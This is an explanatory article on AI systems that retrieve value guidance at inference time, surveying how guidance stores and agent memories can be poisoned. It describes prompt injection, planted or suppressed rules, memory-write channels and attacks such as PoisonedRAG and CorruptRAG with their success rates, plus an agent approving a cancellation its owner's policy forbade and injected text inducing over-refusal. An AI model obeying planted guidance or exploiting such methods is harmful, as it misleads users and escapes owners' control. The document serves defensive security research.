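# Tampering with AI Value Guidance That Is Retrieved at Inference Time

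## What is retrieved value guidance, and why use it?

Value guidance is text that sets out how an AI model should behave, such as principles, policies, safety rules or a user's standing preferences. Many systems built around large language models keep some of this text outside the model, in a database, a file or a memory, and read it while answering. The place where the text is kept is the guidance store, and the text the system fetches from it is retrieved value guidance. Developers like this arrangement because they can change a system's behaviour by editing a document. But anyone else who can edit the document, or influence which part of it the system fetches, can change the system's behaviour too. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone plants or alters stored text so that a system later misbehaves.

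### Weights and context

What a language model writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model answers. The context is all the text the model has to work from when it answers: the user's request, the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and anything the system has fetched. The model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to a response $y$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $x$ is the context. Guidance can be trained into the weights or supplied in the context.

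To put guidance into the weights, developers train the model on examples of better and worse behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model and trains the main model directly on the pairs of answers, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one. Both methods produce a new set of weights $\theta'$, in which the guidance is no longer text that a person could read or delete. *Safety Context Injection* (2026), which proposes adding safety text when the model answers, describes training as expensive to repeat and liable to lag behind new jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

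The other route leaves $\theta$ alone and adds the guidance $g$ to the context, so the model answers from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, g)$. The new behaviour starts with the next request and stops when the guidance is removed. The two routes depend on each other, since a model follows $g$ only because training taught it to follow instructions in its context. Attackers can corrupt training data too, so neither route is inherently safe.

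### How one retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching stored text relevant to a request and adding it to the model's context. Most RAG systems fetch facts. In *IREA*, Han, Yeom and Kim (2026) apply RAG to ethics and call this normative RAG. Their store holds single-sentence norms called "rules of thumb", such as "You should consult your partner before making decisions that affect you both." The request is a short story about an everyday conflict, and the model has to judge whether the person in it acted rightly.

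Before any request arrives, an encoder $f$ turns every stored rule $r$ into a vector $v_r = f(r)$, a list of numbers. An encoder is a model whose training places texts with similar meanings near one another. When a story $s$ comes in, the same encoder produces $v_s = f(s)$, and the system compares it with each rule by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(v_s, v_r) = \frac{v_s \cdot v_r}{\lVert v_s \rVert \, \lVert v_r \rVert}$$

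This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. With vectors of two numbers, $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ score $24/25 = 0.96$, while $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$ score 0. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The system ranks all the rules by this score, takes the $k$ highest (the "top k"), and pastes them into the prompt below the story. The model then gives its verdict.

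The formula measures only similarity, not whether a rule is correct, who wrote it or whether it still applies. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which generates statements of cultural norms, addresses this with a warning above the retrieved statements that they "may describe a different country, group, or situation". The model is told to use them only where they fit, so it has to judge their relevance itself.

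Similarity also works less well for retrieving norms than for retrieving facts. A factual question usually shares names and terms with the document that answers it, but a story about a friend's repeated slights may share almost no words with a rule about keeping one's distance from people who show disrespect. To reduce this mismatch, Han and colleagues have a language model rewrite both texts into a common form, a "situation" followed by a "behaviour", before encoding them. The model rewrites the rules once, in advance, and rewrites each story when it arrives, which takes about two seconds.

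### Systems that search a store

The idea predates normative RAG by some years. *Align on the Fly* (2023) retrieved moral rules and rules from Chinese law for every query. Most of the models it tested did better with the exactly relevant text than with what the retriever found, and searching on every query took time and computation.

A year later Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safe and High-Quality Outputs*, built a much larger store with a method they named Guide-Align. They gave about 153,000 questions to GPT-3.5-turbo, a model with safety training, and had it write guidelines for answering each one. That produced 767,000 guidelines, which they cut to 33,000 by removing near-duplicates. They also trained a retriever on the question-guideline pairs. For each new request, it fetches 20 guidelines, discards those that repeat each other and passes 6 to the model along with the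 request. On 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline, the share of harmless responses rose from 94.4% to 97.9% for Vicuna, a model without extra safety training, and from 97.6% to 99.7% for GPT-4. The gains look small because both models already gave mostly harmless responses, but GPT-4's harmful responses fell from 2.4% to 0.3%. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote all the guidelines, so every system that uses the store takes on that model's standard of safety.

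RAG-Pref stores examples of behaviour instead of rules. It first appeared in *MCP Safety Training* (2025), which explains that the examples push a model towards some actions and away from others, whereas ordinary RAG adds to what the model knows. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) gives the full method and the larger test. The method targets harmful requests worded so that nothing sounds suspicious, sent to models that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The system keeps separate databases of preferred and dispreferred responses. It encodes the request, takes the $k$ nearest entries from each database, and adds them to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with a direction to follow the preferred examples and avoid the dispreferred ones.

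Halloran measured refusals on 115 harmful requests across five open models. No model refused more than 35% of them unaided, and training with DPO or a safety variant of it never raised a model's refusal rate above 47%. RAG-Pref alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 35% to 95%, but raised that of the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, only from 15% to 28%. Halloran also measured helpfulness on general chat benchmarks, but how often the same store makes a model refuse harmless tool requests remains open.

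Halloran also offers a proof that the dispreferred examples add something. The information that both sets carry about the response splits into two terms:

$$I(Y; Z^w, Z^l \mid X) = I(Y; Z^w \mid X) + I(Y; Z^l \mid X, Z^w)$$

Here $X$ is the request, $Y$ the response, and $Z^w$ and $Z^l$ the preferred and dispreferred examples. The last term is positive if the retrieved text changes what the model writes. The proof relies mainly on that assumption, which is also why a corrupted store would matter. On two chat benchmarks, the last term was less than 1% of the total. The refusal tests suggest a larger effect, since ordinary RAG, without the contrast, made two of the models refuse less often than they did with no retrieval. Halloran attributes this to models treating attack examples as behaviour to copy when no refusals are shown beside them.

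*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2026) retrieves entries by their headings rather than by vector similarity. It serves agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Here, the agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent decides when to look up a policy and calls a retrieval tool, which shows a list of headings. It then picks the relevant ones and receives the full entries. Each entry sets out when an action applies, what the agent must check first, who is eligible and what to do.

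The entries also change over time. After each test task, a second agent reads the transcript and a developer's comments, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory as it is. These updates can help with gaps in written policies, defined as cases where the written rule and the organisation's real requirement differ on whether an action is allowed. On airline tasks built around such gaps, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time with the written policy alone, 74% with PolicyBank and 90% with clarifications written by people. On ordinary tasks, its success rate rose only slightly, from 66% to 70%.

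The written policy allowed refunds on insured flights for health or weather reasons. A developer's well-meant correction led the second agent to broaden one entry. The change fixed the cases at hand, but it also made the airline agent approve a voluntary cancellation it should have refused. A later correction narrowed the entry again. Choi and colleagues assume that a trusted developer gives the feedback, and they leave hostile feedback to future work.

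### Systems that load the same text every time

Searching makes sense when the store is too big for the context, but a short set of principles can be included whole. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places an entire constitution, a list of principles in plain language, in the context for every request. The model drafts an answer and then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, it criticises the draft and rewrites it. Bell and colleagues found this especially good at reducing rare but serious violations. They also found the method generally ineffective at undoing a model's safety training, so there are limits to how far text in the context can pull a model from its trained behaviour.

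A second case is the guardrail, a separate model that checks the conversation between a user and the main model and flags what breaks the rules. A conventional guardrail is trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models that instead take a policy along with the content to be checked, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power.

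Having the policy in the context does not guarantee that a model applies it correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty, and asked for the exact set of rules that each conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the whole set right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts that the model could not have seen in training. Missing one rule out of many counts as a failure, so these numbers understate how much of a policy the models grasp, but performance still drops steeply as the policies get harder.

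Agent instruction files are the simplest form. OpenClaw, which runs a personal AI agent on the user's own machine, keeps its guidance in ordinary text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds the operating rules, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and USER.md holds the user's stable preferences. OpenClaw loads all three at the start of every session. If a required file is missing, it inserts a missing-file note and continues.

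The same product's agent also keeps daily notes that can be searched. OpenClaw's *Memory search* describes how the software splits the notes into chunks, looks for matches by vector similarity and by keyword, and merges the two rankings. An optional setting halves a note's weight every 30 days. This matters for assessing risk because a changed line in an old note has an effect only when a search retrieves it, while a changed line in SOUL.md reaches every session.

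### Why developers keep guidance outside the model

The most commonly cited reason for retrieving value guidance is that norms differ and change. Bell and colleagues point out that a hospital, a school and a games company want different things from the same model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a video platform that needs its own policy on young users. One set of weights cannot easily hold all of these requirements. Han and colleagues add that repeatedly retraining a model to keep up with shifting norms may damage its general abilities.

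A more practical reason is that retrieved guidance is faster to set up and update than training. In Halloran's comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters, DPO training took 13.3 hours, while preparing the RAG-Pref databases took about six seconds. The longer prompts offset some of that saving by raising the time to answer the test set from 1.4 to 1.8 hours. OpenAI reports that its internal version of the policy-reading model lets it update safety policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It also reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

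Retrieved guidance can also be inspected. People can read a policy, argue about it and trace a decision back to a clause. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private repository under git, a version-control program, which gives the owner a history of committed changes. This advantage shrinks as the store grows. An owner can read SOUL.md in one sitting, but few people will ever read 33,000 guidelines, and if an agent revises the store after every task, someone has to keep reading it.

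### How much one retrieved rule can do

The normative RAG experiments show roughly how much retrieved guidance can change a model's moral judgments. Han and colleagues used 1,466 moral dilemmas from the Scruples collection. Adding the right one-sentence rule to the context, without changing the weights, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 57.8% to 79.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 70.7% to 86.2%.

The 79.0% result with the "right" rule is best read as an upper limit. Scruples does not include rules, so the researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write one for each story, and a rule written with the story in view is closer to a hint about that case than to a general norm. This does little to reduce the concern about tampering, since an attacker who knows what requests to expect can also tailor text to them. The experiment did not test whether a false rule shifts a model's answers as far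 in the wrong direction.

Retrieving the right rule is harder. With the E5 encoder, plain retrieval ranked it first for 21% of the stories. The situation-and-behaviour rewriting raised this to 35%, the best of the five methods tried with E5, and a stronger encoder reached 43%. So even with the best method and no attacker, E5 ranked a different rule first for nearly two-thirds of the stories. Some of those other rules work just as well, and Qwen's accuracy with the top-ranked rule was 67.9%, about halfway between its accuracy with no rule and with the right one. Giving it ten rules instead of one raised its accuracy to 71.9%.

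A poorly matched rule can be worse than none. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 68.6% when the model received the first result of plain retrieval. Han and colleagues then replaced the tailored rules with 2,000 from a separate collection, which is closer to how a real system would work. All five methods now lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when they supplied a single rule, to between 64.5% and 66.8%. Only Han and colleagues' own method, supplying five or ten rules, improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy over no retrieval. The weaker Qwen model still gained from every method.

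One of their failures in the tests with tailored rules shows how this happens. The story's narrator opens a partner's computer and reads the partner's messages to an ex. The retriever returned a rule that advised ending a relationship with someone who repeatedly violates your privacy. The rule was on topic and reasonable as a norm, but it was advice for the victim of snooping, and the model judged that the narrator had done right.

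## Who could alter the guidance, and at what points?

Nobody had tampered with the rule that misled the model in the snooping story, but an attacker would try to cause the same kind of error on purpose. To judge this risk, security analysts draw up a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what access they have and what they want. Access matters a great deal here because a stored rule passes through several documents and programs before a model acts on it, and different people have access to different ones.

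### The life of one entry

An airline might have a rule that insured customers can get a refund when illness or bad weather stops them flying. Someone writes the rule into a policy document. Software then ingests the document by opening the file, extracting the text and cutting it into chunks. A database stores the chunks, and an encoder indexes them. When a customer asks for a refund, the system retrieves the closest chunks and places them in the model's context, and the model acts on them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) divides this route into six stages in much the same way.

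A change to the policy document itself is hard to notice, since every later copy contains the same change. Ingestion creates another opportunity for tampering, because a person and a program can read the same file differently. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from an open community that publishes security guidance, gives the example of a CV with text that the recruiter can't see but that instructs the screening system to recommend the candidate. A policy file could carry hidden text in the same way.

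Once the chunks are in the database, anyone who can edit it directly avoids any checks the software ran when adding them. The edited rule no longer matches the policy document, so comparing the two would expose the change. Tampering with the index is harder to detect. If someone alters an entry's vector, or its heading in a system like PolicyBank, the text stays exactly as the airline wrote it, but the system stops finding it or finds it for the wrong requests. Xu and colleagues describe attacks on retrieval itself, including some that alter the search query and others that train the encoder to fetch chosen text whenever a particular signal appears. An owner could read every entry in the store and still miss tampering with the index or retrieval.

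In the model's context, the genuine rule sits beside whatever else the system has fetched. A fetched web page or email may contain a prompt injection, an instruction hidden by an attacker who hopes the model will obey it as if it came from the user or operator. On its own, the injection affects only the current conversation. But many agents save notes on what they have read and done, so a refund granted wrongly once can become a precedent for later decisions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) therefore extend the life cycle in *Always-On Agents* past the action to include updating, forgetting, auditing and rolling back. They found that the 435 works in their survey focus more on accumulating and retrieving stored material than on governing it or undoing mistakes.

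### Four kinds of access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups attackers by what they control: the training data, the queries, the model's parameters, or the outside resources the model reads while running. Control of outside resources is the most relevant here, but people in very different positions can have it.

An outsider controls only a web page, email or document that the system will read. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI run by the research organisation MITRE, describes content placed where an agent's tools will pick it up, sometimes tailored so that common queries retrieve it. The outsider has no direct access to the guidance store and relies on the system to bring the text in. NIST points out that the person harmed is often the system's own user, who only asked for a summary or a search.

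An ordinary user of a shared store already has legitimate access to it. What one user writes to a shared memory reaches everyone, whereas separate memories would keep it within that user's sessions. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes a customer-service system in which an attacker corrupts the shared memory with incorrect refund policies, which other agents then consult when making decisions.

Suppliers provide files that other people install, such as software packages, sets of prompts or instruction files for agents. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, lists "prompt packs" among the third-party components that agents load without strong verification. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes how Cisco researchers tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the test, a developer copied a software project, let the agent help and approved the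 installation of a package the project needed. These steps were enough for planted text to reach the agent's persistent memory and influence its system prompt across later sessions and unrelated projects. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt.

An insider has write access to the store or the prompt and can change a rule directly, as someone at xAI did to the prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025. Filters on incoming text don't prevent this. An outsider with stolen staff credentials can do the same, so the insider category covers anyone with write access, whether or not they are staff.

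### What the attacker might want

The most direct approach is to change an existing rule. The altered text keeps the original's heading, its place in the file and any trust readers had in it. Changing a rule usually requires write access. Adding one is easier, but the genuine rule remains in the store, and the model may see both. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker repeatedly reinforces a false pricing rule in an AI travel agent's memory until the agent registers chartered flights as free.

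An attacker may instead want to keep a rule from being retrieved. Deletion does this, and a system such as OpenClaw carries on without the missing file. Someone who can only add entries may manage it too. In a system that fetches the top $k$ entries for a request $s$, the genuine rule $r^*$ reaches the context only if fewer than $k$ others score higher (leaving ties aside):

$$\left|\{\, r : \text{sim}(v_s, v_r) > \text{sim}(v_s, v_{r^*}) \,\}\right| < k$$

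New entries that score higher than $r^*$ can therefore keep it from being retrieved, without any change to its text. The model then relies on its training and whatever else is in the context. The owner may not suspect tampering, since retrieval often misses the best rule even without an attacker, as it did in Han and colleagues' tests.

The last aim is over-refusal, making the system turn down legitimate requests. NIST describes injected text that falsely tells a model it is not permitted to use certain functions. Xu and colleagues list several attacks that make RAG systems refuse requests. Operators may be slow to recognise this as an attack, because a system that refuses too much can look merely cautious.

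In computer security terms, changing or adding a rule violates integrity, and forcing refusals violates availability. Suppressing a safety rule also fits "misuse enablement", a category NIST adds for generative AI that covers getting around restrictions set by the system's owner. Some attackers only want to read private data from the store, which violates confidentiality but leaves the guidance unchanged.

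### How agents write their own memory

An outsider has the best chance of a lasting effect when the agent writes its own memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models such a memory as three parts $(S, W, R)$: $S$ is the store, $W$ is a function that turns context into an update to the store, and $R$ is a function that turns a query into a set of retrieved entries. The outsider cannot change $S$ directly, but can put text into the context that $W$ uses.

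Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write. The channels differ in their trigger, which starts the write, and their write authority, which determines what the agent stores.

- In an explicit instruction-executed write, some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores what the text specifies. The instruction is both the trigger and the authority. Users need this feature, but a model reads all its context as one sequence and may obey the same instruction when it comes from a web page.
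- In a system prompt-driven write, a standing policy tells the agent to save certain kinds of information. Any incoming content can trigger the write, and the model judges whether it qualifies. Dash and colleagues found the criteria in OpenClaw's prompt vague, along the lines of saving what is relevant or important. A false statement that looks useful can meet such a test without containing any command.
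- In a compaction-driven write, the agent summarises its history into memory because the context is nearly full or the session is ending. The summarising prompt and the model's own judgment decide what survives. These prompts typically do not require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so a stranger's claim can end up alongside the user's own wishes.
- In an experience-to-procedure write, the agent finishes a task and turns what it did into a reusable skill. A new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction from the user can trigger this, and the agent decides for itself whether the episode is worth keeping.

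The first channel is a direct write, while in the other three the model infers what to store. PolicyBank updates its entries after each task, which resembles the fourth channel, but a developer's comments guide PolicyBank's changes.

Dash and colleagues consider stored procedures a higher-impact target than other memories because they govern what the agent does, while facts and records of past tasks only inform its reasoning. Some agents revise these procedures as they use them. The revision process treats any step that ran without error as validated, so a planted step can survive each revision and later steps can come to depend on it.

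The attack works only if the agent writes to memory, what it writes serves the attacker, and a later session retrieves it. Even so, the attacks in Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, succeeded about half the time on average across two agents.

Their threat model covers only outside attackers. It excludes anyone who can modify the memory or system prompt directly, anyone who can act as a user, and any store that several users share. It also assumes that the attacker does not know which model is in use. It covers a supplier only when the agent reads the supplied file as ordinary outside content. These exclusions make sense for a study of how untrusted text becomes trusted memory, but the results cannot be used to estimate the risk from a colleague with edit rights, who needs none of the four channels.

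### Why a planted norm differs from a planted fact

Dash and colleagues classify policies and preferences as "factual memory", along with domain knowledge. That is reasonable for describing storage, but planted norms probably call for different defences from planted facts. What follows is inferred from how these systems work, not from experiments.

The timetable can expose a planted claim that a flight leaves at nine, but a planted rule allowing refunds for voluntary cancellations need not conflict with any outside fact. The rule is wrong because the airline never adopted it, so the useful check is who wrote it and whether they had the authority. Norms set by a law or a published policy are easier to check because there is an official copy. Other planted norms may clash with the model's safety training. Bell and colleagues found that text in the context can do little to undo that training,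 so a planted rule demanding something flagrantly harmful would probably fail in many cases. But training gives the model little reason to prefer one answer over another on refund terms or when to ask a manager for approval, and a false rule on such matters can look sensible.

Norms can also apply more widely. *PoisonedRAG*, an attack that Xu and colleagues use as a standard example, plants passages to change the answers to questions the attacker knows in advance. A rule about when to seek approval could affect thousands of requests that nobody has foreseen. The rule is most certain to have this wide effect in a file like SOUL.md, because in a searched store, a very general rule may not resemble any one request closely enough for the system to retrieve it.

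The most important difference between a guidance store and a store of facts seems to be that the owner wants the model to obey the norms in the guidance store. NIST lists defences against prompt injection that filter instructions out of third-party text or tell the model to disregard them. A store of facts can still be useful after this, because the model needs only the information. In a guidance store, the same defences would block the genuine rules along with the planted ones. The system has to follow the genuine entries and ignore planted ones that may read exactly like them.

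Ding and colleagues' scheme can represent this distinction. It describes each stored item by its authority (what permits it to influence an action) and its "actionability" (whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act). A system that recorded these properties could require more proof of origin for a policy than for a piece of evidence.

### How security bodies classify the threat

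The official catalogues mostly classify the threat by where the planted text is or how it got there. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers data that a retrieval system indexes, while its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers an agent's memory and current conversation. A narrower entry, MITRE's *Memory*, notes that users control an agent's memories through normal conversation, so injected text can create them too.

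OWASP keeps one list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. OWASP (2026) revised the first list after checking expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection still ranks first, and the new list includes "data and model poisoning" and "vector and embedding weaknesses". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The sixth entry on that list is memory and context poisoning, which they say reshapes behaviour long after the first interaction.

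| Source | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Knowledge base poisoning | Planted text in a RAG database that steers answers to particular queries |
| NIST | Inhibiting capabilities | Injected text telling a model that it may not use certain functions |
| MITRE | RAG poisoning | False information, instructions or fake entries in indexed data |
| MITRE | AI agent context poisoning | Instructions or preferences added to an agent's memory or conversation |
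| OWASP | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how a system generates, stores or retrieves vectors and embeddings |
| Sotiropoulos | Memory and context poisoning | False knowledge or hidden triggers in RAG stores, memory or context |

The same false refund rule can therefore be classed as a vector weakness or RAG poisoning if it is in a RAG database, and as memory poisoning if it is in an agent's notes. If it arrived in a supplier's package, OWASP's separate entry for supply chains also applies. None of the definitions in the table distinguishes planted rules from planted facts, although several of OWASP's scenarios involve rules, including a false treatment guideline in a medical system.

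Xu and colleagues classify research papers by the first point at which an attack or defence acts. In 42 of the 64 attack papers they surveyed, the attack starts by planting content before retrieval. In 5 it manipulates retrieval, in 1 it exploits the context and in 16 it extracts private data. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers cover defences that act mainly on the store. Planted content is somewhat better defended than these counts suggest, because a defence that acts later can still catch it.

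Their other comparison, which bears more directly on value guidance, is between attacks on known requests and attacks meant to affect many requests the attacker cannot predict. A planted general rule would be an attack of the second kind. That kind is covered by 31 of the attack papers, some of them about extracting data, but by only 2 of the defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers. A defence that works on a fixed list of questions may therefore offer little assurance against a false rule that applies to whatever users ask.

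## How easily can retrieval systems be poisoned?

Most research on poisoning concerns systems that retrieve facts, and a smaller part concerns opinions. In these experiments, an attacker usually succeeds if they can add text to the store and know which question to target. Either condition may not hold for a store of value guidance, so the experimental set-ups matter here as much as the success rates.

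### The two conditions

Most later work builds on *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) released in 2024 and published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook.

The planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the $k$ nearest to the targeted question, so that the system fetches it. The generation condition is that the text, once in the context, must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because text that is easy to retrieve may contain nothing persuasive.

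Zou and colleagues measure the result over $M$ target questions:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{LLM}(q_i,\, E(q_i; D \cup P)) = a_i\big]$$

ASR is the attack success rate, $q_i$ is a target question, and $a_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. $D$ is the genuine database, $P$ is the set of planted texts, and $E$ is the function that picks the $k$ texts nearest to the question. The bracket equals 1 when the model answers $a_i$ and 0 otherwise. The attacker adds texts to $D$ without changing or removing any.

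In the harder version of the test, the attacker could add five texts to the database for each target question but could not read the database or query the retriever or the model. Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, whose databases held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts from Wikipedia and the web. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. Across all eight models tested, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

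A large database gave almost no protection. The planted texts compete only with the few genuine passages closest to the question, so adding millions of passages on other subjects doesn't make the attack harder. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million pieces, the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time.

The comparison attacks show that poisoned text must both be retrieved and lead the model to give the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, the system always retrieved text designed only for retrieval, but that text produced the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Text designed only to produce that answer succeeded 69% of the time, even though the system retrieved only about half of it. A false passage about a subject already resembles questions on that subject, so an attacker can partly meet the retrieval condition without designing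 the text for retrieval.

These figures come from a setting that favours the attacker. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model often saw no genuine passage. When the system retrieved 50 texts for each HotpotQA question, the success rate fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high given that about nine in ten of the retrieved texts were genuine. The attack also succeeded less often against an agent that could search several times before answering, with rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections.

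The effect was also narrow. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. It fetched a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

### One text instead of five

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that planting five texts per question takes a lot of work and is easy to notice. They checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that for most, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. Five planted texts would therefore far outnumber the genuine relevant passages.

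Their own attack, CorruptRAG, uses one text per question. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can often learn it by asking the system beforehand. Across four OpenAI models and the same three collections, CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text, succeeded 52% to 83% of the time. The retriever fetched both attacks' texts almost every time, so the difference came from the generation condition. Increasing the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30 barely reduced CorruptRAG's success.

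In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AuthChain, another single-text attack, which targets questions that require several linked facts. They explain that a single text usually struggles because models tend to prefer answers that several retrieved documents share and that agree with what the models learned in training. AuthChain still succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions, averaged over six models. The retriever found its texts slightly less often than PoisonedRAG's, so here too the gain came from how well the texts persuaded the models.

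In *ToxicRAG* (September 2026), Lu, Li and colleagues compared the most recent of these attacks, also called ToxicRAG, with the earlier ones, allowing each attack one text per question. The attacker knows the question and chooses the false answer, but has no access to the system's model or retriever. The table gives the range of success rates across four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For CorruptRAG, it shows the stronger of two versions.

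| Attack, with one text per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions, and the different attacks may not have been tested on the same 100. The databases were also tiny samples of the originals. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and then added 100 planted ones, so planted passages made up nearly half the database.

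In this comparison, CorruptRAG did worse than in its own paper on all three collections, while AuthChain did worse on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO but slightly better on Natural Questions. The studies used different models, databases and scoring, which is why Xu and colleagues warn against ranking headline success rates from different studies. The more reliable finding is that four research groups, using different models, all got one or a few planted texts to override genuine evidence in a large share of cases.

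### Steering opinions

Questions such as whether the state should regulate genetic testing are closer to questions of value because, unlike factual questions, they have no right answer that someone can check.

*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can question a system as often as they like and alter a few of the documents it draws on, but cannot see its internals. The attacker chooses documents that already argue for their side, so they don't need to invent any facts, and makes the system more likely to retrieve them. The model then summarises a one-sided selection. The paper reports that the stance of the answers shifted towards the attacker's side by 50% on average, and that the opinions of people who read those answers shifted by about 20%.

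FlippedRAG targets one controversial question at a time. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to shift the answers to many questions on the same topic. They used more than 80 topics from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments for and against public policies. A language model wrote up to 40 questions on each topic, as different users might ask them. For each topic, the attacker altered five documents that took the desired side and that the system had ranked least relevant.

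A second model scored the stance of each answer as 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral and 2 for supporting. Gong and colleagues then calculated how far the scores moved on average. The attack produced an average change of 0.49 with one model and 0.48 with another. However, answers to controversial questions vary from one run to the next even when nobody interferes, so they subtracted that natural variation:

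$$\Delta\text{ASV} = \text{ASV}_{\text{attacked}} - \text{ASV}_{\text{clean}}$$

ASV stands for average stance variation. The net effects were 0.26 and 0.24, about half the headline figure. If one answer in four moved a single step, for example from neutral to supporting, the net change would be 0.25. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same task, had a net effect of about 0.1.

This result is much weaker than the 90% rates for single factual questions, which suggests that attacks are less effective when they target many questions at once. A text that has to rank well for dozens of differently worded questions can't match any of them as closely as a text written for just one. Small shifts can still matter when many people use the system. In Gong and colleagues' user experiment, participants' views on the topics moved by more than 16% after they used the poisoned system.

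Gong and colleagues also point out that fact-checking does little against this kind of attack. If every document in the context honestly states one side's view, a fact-checker has nothing to correct. The problem is which documents were selected, and a reader can't see that from any one document.

### How much the system's design matters

The studies so far mostly attacked the simplest design, in which the system retrieves once and the model answers. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, May 2026) compared that design with three others. All four used GPT-5-mini and were tested on the same 921 factual questions, each with one planted document.

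The agentic design lets the model search repeatedly, reword its searches and decide when it has enough evidence. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one retrieved document and debate the answer, then another copy reads the discussion and chooses the final answer. The recursive design gives the model far more material, typically about 2,600 passages, and lets it write code to search and compare them.

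Korn planted either a CorruptRAG text or a plain contradiction, which was a naturally written passage that stated the false answer but wasn't specially written to be retrieved or believed. The attack columns count only questions that the design had answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted document.

| Design | Accuracy without an attack | Success of plain contradiction | Success of CorruptRAG |
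|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

CorruptRAG was more than three times as successful against simple retrieval as against the recursive design, although the two designs were almost equally accurate without an attack. Korn can't say how much of the recursive design's advantage comes from better reasoning and how much from dilution, since its planted document was one among thousands rather than one among ten. The recursive design was also slower, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for the agentic design and 6.4 for simple retrieval.

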